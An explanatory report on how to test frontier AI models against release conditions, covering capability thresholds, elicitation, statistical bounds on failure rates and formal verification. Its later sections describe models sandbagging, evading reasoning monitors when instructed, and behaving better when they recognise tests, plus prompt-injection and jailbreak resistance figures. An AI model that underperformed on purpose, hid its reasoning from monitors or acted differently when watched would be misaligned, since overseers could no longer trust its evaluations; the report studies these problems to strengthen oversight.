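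The actor matters because a model that adds nothing to an expert's abilities may add a great deal to a beginner's. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, compares the policies that 12 developers had published by December 2025. Nine of them used capability thresholds. The table gives four of the thresholds for biological and related weapons (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

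| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What they could then do | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful", compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | "Significantly help" |
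| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm "at severe scale" | More expected harm than without generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | Experts, or people with medium skills | Experts: a new threat. Others: a known one | "Meaningful uplift" |

One model could cross some of these thresholds and not others. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 has the practical advantage of a fixed baseline, which doesn't rise when a competitor releases a stronger model. But none of the four thresholds contains a number, and two careful assessors could disagree about what is "meaningful". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each of the 12 developers below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and found that their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

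Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds leave room for judgment while the science is young. That is a reasonable case for keeping the threshold itself qualitative, but a developer can still publish, before testing starts, the tasks and scores it will use to apply the threshold to a particular model. The EU's code of practice partly addresses this. According to METR, it calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one the model has not reached, so a developer whose model has passed every tier must define a higher one.

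### Compute: easy to check, weakly related to danger

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is by far the easiest threshold to check. For a typical language model it is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion such weights and 40 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ at which California's law applies. An official can cross-check the figure against the hardware. If 31,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and are busy 40% of the time, they need about 90 days. The developer knows the total before training begins, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's skill as a tester.

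Training compute is an unreliable measure of capability because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained two years after legislators set a threshold needs only an eighth of the compute to match one that was at the threshold when they set it. Developers can also make a small model more capable by training it on a large model's answers or by specialising it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a life-science model with its own safety document, the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which includes tests on virology and on predicting how proteins behave. No one could have used a general compute figure to distinguish that model from one trained on legal contracts.

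Compute is still useful for deciding which models require testing. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary round of testing, and a regulator can lower the compute threshold as training methods improve. But low compute is a poor reason to exempt a model from testing, particularly in biology, where a small specialised model may pose more risk than a large general one.

### Benchmarks, experts and trials with novices

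Testers have three main ways to measure a dangerous ability. An automated benchmark scores the model on a fixed set of tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model to see how much they can accomplish. An uplift trial compares what people achieve with the model to what others achieve with only ordinary tools.

| Method | Cost and speed | What a high result establishes | What a low result can rule out |
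|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Often tens of thousands of dollars or less; hours or days once somebody has built it | The model can do these tasks | Harms that require these tasks, if elicitation was good |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' time for days or weeks | The model can contribute to a realistic attack | Little, since other experts might do better |
| Uplift trial | Dozens or hundreds of participants; usually months | The model makes such people more successful | Large gains for people like the participants, using that model |

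Of these methods, only benchmarks are fast enough to repeat on every version of a model. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology questions, on which experts score 21.6%. It scored about the same on a revised version of the test that is harder to pass with shortcuts, which is decent evidence that the model knows the material.

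A score on written questions is still only a proxy for what a novice could do in a laboratory, and developers have begun to build tests closer to real work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which Astra had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. In another, the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support. That test used 21 results that academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model can't have memorised them, but the sample is small.

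Experts can follow up a promising lead, which a fixed benchmark does not allow, so they are good at establishing that a model has an ability. But they may overestimate how much the model would help a beginner, because an expert notices a wrong answer that a beginner would follow for weeks.

An uplift trial directly tests whether AI models help beginners do a task. Active Site, a research organisation, ran one in a laboratory in mid-2025, with 153 novices and harmless tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. It randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the others completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main result and showed no detectable difference between the groups. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but that gap could have been due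 to chance.

The trial gave much more direct evidence than an exam, but it left much uncertain. With groups of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and a 6-point improvement would have nearly doubled the success rate. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025, while a regulator in December 2026 has to decide about much stronger ones. Starting a similar trial once a model is ready would delay its release by months, so a practical condition might require a benchmark for each release and an uplift trial once a year. Between trials, the developer would have to treat a large rise in the benchmark score as a sign that the last trial was out of date.

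### Elicitation: how one model scored 70% and 100%

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard test setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and scores higher for using fewer actions. The games don't test a dangerous capability, but they show clearly how much a score depends on the harness, the software that passes the model each new screen, returns its moves to the game and determines what it can remember.

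OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of earlier events. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

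By September the gap was wider. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapted one. More reasoning didn't always help. With the standard harness, the model scored twice as high with reasoning turned off (35.2%) as with low effort. Spending more didn't always help either, since the best run with the standard harness cost $26,098 and the best with the adapted one cost $18,817. The same weights, with the same training compute, therefore scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on the harness and reasoning effort.

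ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and reports results from the other to show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For checking a danger threshold, the higher score is the relevant one, because an attacker will use whichever harness works better. If a release condition set the limit at 80% on such a test without specifying the setup, a developer could make the same model pass or fail by choosing the setup.

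Developers also have less incentive to investigate a low score on a weapons test, where a higher score would bring costly safeguards and delay. OpenAI looked into its low score on simple games because staff were puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics could barely play them. Only seven of the 12 policies that METR compared committed the developer to drawing out a model's full ability. A release condition can correct for this by letting an outside tester choose the setup. SecureBio had such an arrangement with OpenAI, which suggested ways to get the best performance but let SecureBio decide how to test.

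Refusals can also lower a score without reducing the model's underlying ability. SecureBio therefore excluded refused questions from its scores and tested a version with the biological safeguards removed. Testers with access only to the public version measure a mixture of ability and safeguards, and can't conclude much about either.

### Why an ability is easier to show than to rule out

A single working exploit proves that a model can write exploits, but a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it can't, because the testers may have used the wrong prompt, given the model poor tools or stopped too early. To show that the model lacks the ability, they would have to test every method that a future user might try.

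Testers can miss an ability by chance if they make too few attempts. Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of attempts. Testers who make ten attempts have only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed (1 − 0.98¹⁰), but an attacker who automates 200 attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success. When success is easy to recognise, as it is with a break-in, the attacker can ignore the failed attempts.

Testers can draw a stronger conclusion by testing an ability that the harm requires. If nobody can carry out an attack without first mapping the target's network, and the model repeatedly fails to map simple networks despite good tools and further training, then it cannot carry out the attack alone. Easy tests are best used this way, because failing one is informative. The argument is weaker if the attacker can complete the missing step another way, such as with ordinary software or a hired specialist.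 It therefore works better for a threshold about what a model can do by itself than for one about how much it helps people.

Testers can usually claim only that they could not get the model to reach the threshold with a stated amount of effort. In the hospital example, they might report that two experienced testers spent 300 hours with specified tools and made up to 50 attempts at each exercise. A reviewer can compare that with the effort a criminal gang could make. If a gang could easily put in ten times as much, a low score does not rule out the harm.

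### How a safety margin changes the verdict

Suppose the model in the hospital example solves 82 of the 200 exercises, or 41%. If the exercises are a fair sample of the break-ins that matter, the standard error is

√(0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 34% to 48%. The top of the interval is below the threshold of 50%, so the model appears to pass.

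The interval accounts for chance in which exercises the testers used, but not for weak elicitation. Suppose the testers retest the developer's previous model with better tools and its score rises by 10 points. If they expect a similar rise for the current model, its estimate becomes 51%, with an interval of about 44% to 58%. The model then no longer passes, even though the testers have run no new exercises on it. A 10-point allowance isn't excessive, given the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores.

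| | Estimate | 95% interval | Verdict against a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as measured | 41% | 34–48% | Below |
| With a 10-point allowance | 51% | 44–58% | Cannot rule out that the model is above |

To pass with the allowance, the model could solve at most 66 exercises. Adding more exercises wouldn't make it pass. If it solved 820 out of 2,000, the interval would shrink to about 39–43%, but adding the allowance would raise that to 49–53%, which still includes the threshold. The developer would do better to spend the money on elicitation, because strong evidence that little ability remains hidden would justify a smaller allowance.

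The calculation also assumes that the exercises are independent. If the testers built 20 networks and made ten slight variations of each, a model that can break into one variation can probably break into the other nine. In the extreme case, the test has only 20 independent exercises, and the interval around 41% runs from about 19% to 63%. That is too wide to show whether the model is below the threshold, even without an allowance. A report should therefore give the number of distinct problems as well as the number of tasks.

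The second verdict in the table is neither a pass nor a fail, so a release condition has to specify what happens when the result is unclear. An unclear result blocks release or triggers the safeguards if the developer must show that the model is below the threshold, but it allows release if a regulator must show that the model is above it. The rule for unclear results is the part of the condition most likely to matter, since such results are common near a threshold. The developer may fairly object that putting the burden of proof on it penalises imprecise tests as well as dangerous models, but it is best placed to make the tests more precise.

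The allowance for gains from better elicitation is a matter of judgment, and developers will push for a small one. The drafter should fix the method for choosing it before anyone knows the model's score. One method is to use the largest such gain on any of the last three models. That figure would probably be too low just after a breakthrough in tools, but an outsider could at least check it.

### Thresholds crossed in 2026

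In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution and turned on the associated safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm (*ChatGPT agent System Card*). In cybersecurity, it first treated a released model as High capability in February 2026.

Astra's result then went from unclear to clear in less than four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on a few days of internal tests and experts' assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

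OpenAI had announced by 1 September that Astra met the threshold, and its tests show how methods can be combined. Astra first scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the flaws were public, Astra might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. These flaws were in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Finally, experts directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that escaped the browser's protections when someone opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

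A test on 20 software flaws was more than enough to show that the model was dangerous, though it would be too small to show that a model was safe. The two new flaws were enough to address the concern about memorised answers. The threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, and it is less clear that one browser and one operating system meet that requirement. OpenAI had to judge whether they did, and it chose the more cautious reading.

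Outside testing has since produced similar evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers reviewed its security and, unlike the designers of a typical exercise, did not deliberately leave a way in. Both Astra models solved it. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result reflects their ability rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

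Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the November system card, quotes OpenAI's latest findings, which complete the sequence:

| Date | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology and chemistry |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | Critical in cybersecurity not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra, before release | Critical in cybersecurity |
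| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and chemistry |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra only | High in AI self-improvement |

For OpenAI's strongest models, then, it is already settled whether they are below the lower thresholds, and the open question in biology is whether they have reached the Critical threshold. According to METR's account of the framework, a model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical. This is sensible because a test that can show whether a model helps novices may be far too easy to show whether it helps experts. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models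 should be designated Critical in biology but is not confident about this.

### When the model outgrows the test

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench showed that the model was at or above the level of the hardest task, but not how far above. Two models with perfect scores could differ greatly in what they can do against a real target.

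An easy test can help rule out danger while models still fail it. Once they pass it, the developer needs a harder test to support the claim that its model is below the threshold. This can happen within a year. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November. Some of that rise came from a better harness, but a regulator relying on the benchmark would have needed a harder test either way. Sealing the questions, as the US government does with its classified cyber benchmark, keeps them out of training data but doesn't stop models from becoming capable enough to answer them.

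Harder tests take time to build, especially in biology, where only a few specialists can write the questions and someone has to confirm the answers. Drafters of release conditions can plan for this by retiring a test once any model scores above, say, 90% on it, and requiring a replacement before the next release. Until then, the developer should not be able to use the old test as evidence of safety. Without this rule, a missing measurement would be treated as reassuring, though a developer might object that the rule punishes it for test-makers' delays.

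### When a model underperforms on purpose

The methods described so far assume that a score is low because the model lacks ability or the testers lack skill. A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Training might produce this behaviour without any developer intending it, and a model that can tell when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) could underperform only on tests.

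There is evidence that current models can deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes experiments in which the company instructed the model to evade the systems that monitor its reasoning. Astra was then able to underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it. An assessor therefore can't rely on a clean record of Astra's reasoning to prove that it didn't hold back on its real capability tests. The experiments don't show that it did hold back on those tests, because in the experiments it had been told to evade monitoring.

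Testers can check scores for signs of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. They should look more closely at a model that does well on hard biology questions but badly on easier ones that need the same knowledge, or at a new version that scores below the old one. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for the High biology threshold, and mentions sandbagging as a worry. SecureBio's results for the same model were mixed, with small gains on two virology and pathogen tests and losses on two others. Changes in training could easily produce that pattern without sandbagging. Where the score would decide a release, the developer should have to investigate any drop and report what it finds.

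A stronger check is to train a copy of the model on similar tasks and test it again. Training rewards correct answers, so a model that already has the ability will tend to show it after a small amount of training. If the score jumps, testers may not be able to tell whether the model already had the ability or learned it during the training. This hardly matters for a model with open weights, because anyone who downloads it can do the same training. It matters more for a hosted model, but a jump after little training would still be a good reason to widen the safety margin. The method doesn't rely on the model's descriptions of its own abilities, but it could in principle fail if the model kept underperforming during the training.

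### Ability that arrives after the test

A model can cross a capability threshold after release even if nobody changes its weights. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier model's abilities depend on its context, its prompts, and the tools and systems that people connect to it. For example, when ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run its own programs in one maze game, the model wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict where the guards would move, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Customers can build similar setups around any hosted model that can write code, and some will be better than anything the testers had.

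Further training can make a model more capable. Developers who publish a model's weights can test for this by doing that training themselves before release. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even these did not reach the High threshold. This is much better evidence than a test of the model as published. But the result only covers the training methods and data OpenAI had at the time, and downloaded copies will still be available when better methods exist.

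The margin below the threshold can be smaller for a hosted service, because the developer can test the model again and add safeguards if its ability has grown. The condition should state what triggers a new test, such as a tool that lets the model run code, a cheaper way to run many attempts, or a fixed number of months. The developer of an open-weight model can also repeat the tests, but it can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. The margin at release therefore has to be wide enough to cover tools and training methods developed in later years, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate how wide that is.

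## Checking whether a model has a required safety property

OpenAI's strongest models are already above several capability thresholds, so the case for releasing them depends on their behaviour and the safeguards around them. Like tests of ability, tests of behaviour can reveal a danger but can't rule one out. A model that gives 3,000 harmless answers in testing may still give harmful ones to the different requests the public will send.

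### Three claims that sound alike

"Our model doesn't help with cyberattacks" could mean any of these:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A failure rate on stated inputs | The model gives usable help with fewer than one in 1,000 requests from this collection | A random sample from the collection and a reliable way to grade the answers |
| A failure rate in real use | It gives usable help with fewer than one in 1,000 of the requests the public will send | The same, plus grounds to think that the collection resembles real requests and that the model behaves the same outside a test |
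| "Never" | No request will ever get usable help | A proof that covers every possible input |

Testers can establish a failure rate on stated inputs before release. No number of passed tests establishes "never", and a single failure refutes it.

A failure rate in real use is hard to establish, even with plenty of data. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with driverless cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. Companies testing cars in California used to report how often the self-driving system disengaged, but they drove different routes in different conditions, so a low figure could reflect a good system or easy roads. Federal crash reports count crashes without adjusting for how far each company's cars drove. A count of harmful chatbot answers is just as hard to interpret without the total number of requests.

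### What a clean result can establish

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and testers draw *n* requests at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result, they set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

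p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which works well for samples of more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who might conclude that a procedure carried no risk of a disastrous complication because they had not yet seen one.

For an AI service that handles 100 million requests a day, the rule gives these limits:

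| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

So a model that passes all 3,000 tests could still fail 100,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower, because the rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug regulators also use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is.

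The figures in the table apply when testers sample from all user requests. If a condition covers only requests for help with a cyberattack, and these are one in 10,000 requests, the service gets 10,000 of them a day. In that case, 3,000 tests without a failure on such requests are still consistent with ten failures a day.

With one failure in a sample of n requests, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so testers need about 4,700 requests to support the same claim of one in 1,000. The release condition should also cap the number of attempts, because a developer may be tempted to fix the failing answer and draw new samples until one has no failures. A model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a single test of 3,000 requests, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

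Testers often have earlier evidence as well, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using it. In Bayesian statistics, a tester starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate is, and updates it with the test results. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives a result close to 3/n. Another common prior, also meant to be neutral, gives about 1.9/n. The paper recommends a prior that states what the tester knows, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". Under a release condition, this could let a developer count clean tests of its previous model. That is reasonable only if the new model behaves similarly, and the developer may have retrained it to change its behaviour. A drafter who wants two assessors to reach the same answer should specify which earlier results count.

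### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to test flight-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the software may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, it can fail only about once in ten billion hours. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

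Butler and Finelli also examined two apparent ways around the problem. Engineers can fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Engineers can also have separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote, which works if the versions fail independently. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A developer that uses one AI model to check another relies on a similar assumption, but two models trained on similar data may miss the same problems.

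Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

RAND's figure of 275 million miles for driverless cars, from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, is the rule of three applied to road deaths, or three divided by the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a developer would need to observe about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)², to measure a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, which a fleet of 100 cars would need about 400 years to drive. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to test a claim about injuries.

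Waymo, a driverless-car company, has since collected data on that scale by carrying passengers. Waymo (2026) reports that by the end of March its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. The evidence is impressive, but most of it could not have existed before release. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

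Testing time is less of an obstacle for AI models, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testers could measure very low failure rates in a system that runs much faster in testing than in use. They also note that someone must check whether each output is correct. For a language model, this may be the most expensive part of testing. If an AI grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, people would have to read about 30,000 harmless answers after a run of 300 million tests. A large developer could probably support a claimed failure rate of one in 100,000 this way, but not one in a billion.

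### Requests the testers did not choose

The rule of three applies to real use only if real requests resemble the test requests. Suppose a model never fails in short conversations but fails in 5% of very long ones. If only ten of 3,000 test conversations are very long, the model has a 60% chance of passing every test, in which case the testers will report a failure rate below 0.1%. If a tenth of the public's conversations are very long, the real rate is 0.5%.

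Developers can narrow this gap by building tests from records of real use. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from its coding agent, Codex. The model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Another OpenAI test set contains conversations based on real ones that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set do not represent ordinary traffic, so an official could use it to compare two models but not to estimate a real-world failure rate.

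Attackers cause a worse problem, because the rule of three bounds the average failure rate over randomly drawn requests. An attacker looks for requests that will fail, learns from each refusal and may need only one success. A model that fails on one random request in a billion could still fail every time somebody uses a particular phrase.

Even a model with a high average score may have little protection against repeated attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts at indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88).

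OpenAI uses a more suitable measure for jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation. An automated attacker gets *n* attempts and can adjust to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. A release condition could likewise require that the model give no unsafe help in, say, 10,000 attempts by an attacker that the developer did not train it against. The result would describe how much effort the model withstood, and it could become outdated if a better attacker appeared.

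### China's question banks

China has the most complete official test of what a model will say. Under rules from 2023, a provider must carry out a security assessment and register its service if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people (Carvao, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, 2026). *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national standards committee TC260, set sample sizes and pass marks. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), published as national standard GB/T 45654-2025, kept the main ones and took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T standards are formally recommendations, but this one supports the official filing process.

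The standard lists 31 risks. Seventeen concern political and social content or discrimination, including incitement to subvert state power, terrorism, pornography and bias by gender or region. The others cover commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

| What the test covers | Size of question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
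|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, covering 17 risks | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

Only the 90% pass mark is in the standard's main text. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods. On refusals, the main text requires only that the model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously solicit illegal or unhealthy content, and answer the rest.

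Much of this design is good. The pass marks are fixed in advance, the questions are sampled at random, and the provider must update the banks at least once a month. The 90% applies to the model's output before any filter changes it. The limit on refusals also stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive, because the bank of answerable questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, beliefs and history.

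The pass marks are low, however. A model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and pass. Because the bank needs only 50 questions on each of the 17 main risks, a model could fail every question on three of them, about 75 in a typical sample, and still pass if it did well on the rest. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89%, just below the limit, would also pass by chance about one time in six. A separate pass mark for each risk would stop models from passing after failing an entire risk, but it would require larger samples.

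The provider also writes its own test questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but the instructions for building the test banks don't require the provider to keep the test questions out of training. Under the 2024 document, a provider could assess itself if the people responsible for the company, for the assessment and for the legal part of the assessment signed the report. It could also report that it met the requirements only in part, provided it explained why.

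A pass therefore establishes a failure rate on the provider's own questions. It does not cover persistent attackers or the dangers that most concern frontier developers. The 2024 document urged providers to be cautious about AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in making malware or biological weapons, but it set no tests for these. The current standard does not name these dangers among its 31 risks.

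### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's engine software did during emissions tests. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers that it thought they were testing it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the finding an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

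Testers could calculate how much evaluation awareness weakens a result if they knew how common it was. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other (1 − a) × n tests are informative, so the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − a) × n)

If a model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests as tests, passing all of them supports a failure rate in ordinary use below 1%, not 0.1%, because only the 300 unrecognised tests are evidence of how it behaves there. If it recognises all 3,000, the result puts no upper limit on that failure rate.

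It is hard to measure how often a model recognises a test, because it may do so without writing that it has. Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's notes on the results, the model's internal activity suggested awareness that its text did not mention in 6.5% of turns, while the text mentioned awareness in only 1.1%. Reading the text alone would therefore have missed most of the cases. In June 2026, Anthropic also reported significant and partly unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos 5.

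A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. However, an assessor would see the same clean record from a well-behaved model and from one that behaves well only when watched. According to Transformer, Apollo Research concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of GPT-6 Astra "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, because the model so often recognised the tests. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises similar doubts about OpenAI's own tests, and does not rule out that the model is faking good behaviour.

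Researchers can try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, then repeat the test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers identified patterns of internal activity associated with evaluations and altered them while the model was running, which made it mention testing less often. If misbehaviour rises after such a change, the ordinary test understated the problem. No increase is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers may have suppressed the model's comments about testing without removing its awareness.

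A release condition should require the developer to report how many tests the model recognised as tests, judging by both its text and its internal activity, and to exclude them from the count. It should also state what happens if too few tests remain. Anthropic withheld the full results of Claude Haiku 4.5's tests involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime because the model had so often recognised the scenarios. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying it did not trust the results to represent real situations. Withholding them was honest, but if release had required a pass, an official would have needed to know whether a missing result counted as a failure.

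Unplanned incidents can also change an assessment. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations.

### Proving a property instead of sampling it

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those attackers have not yet found, and it holds whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes what such a proof would need. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or that the chance of a violation is below some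 limit.

For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how insulin changes blood sugar, and the specification would be a range that blood sugar must stay within. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of sensor readings could lead the system to give a dose that takes the patient's blood sugar outside that range.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks for experimental aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 artificial neurons. Frontier models are much larger, and nobody designed their internal workings to be easy to analyse. NASA's Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is manageable only for systems whose designers planned for it. Dalrymple and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having a smaller, trusted component check the actions or programs that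 a large, untrusted model proposes.

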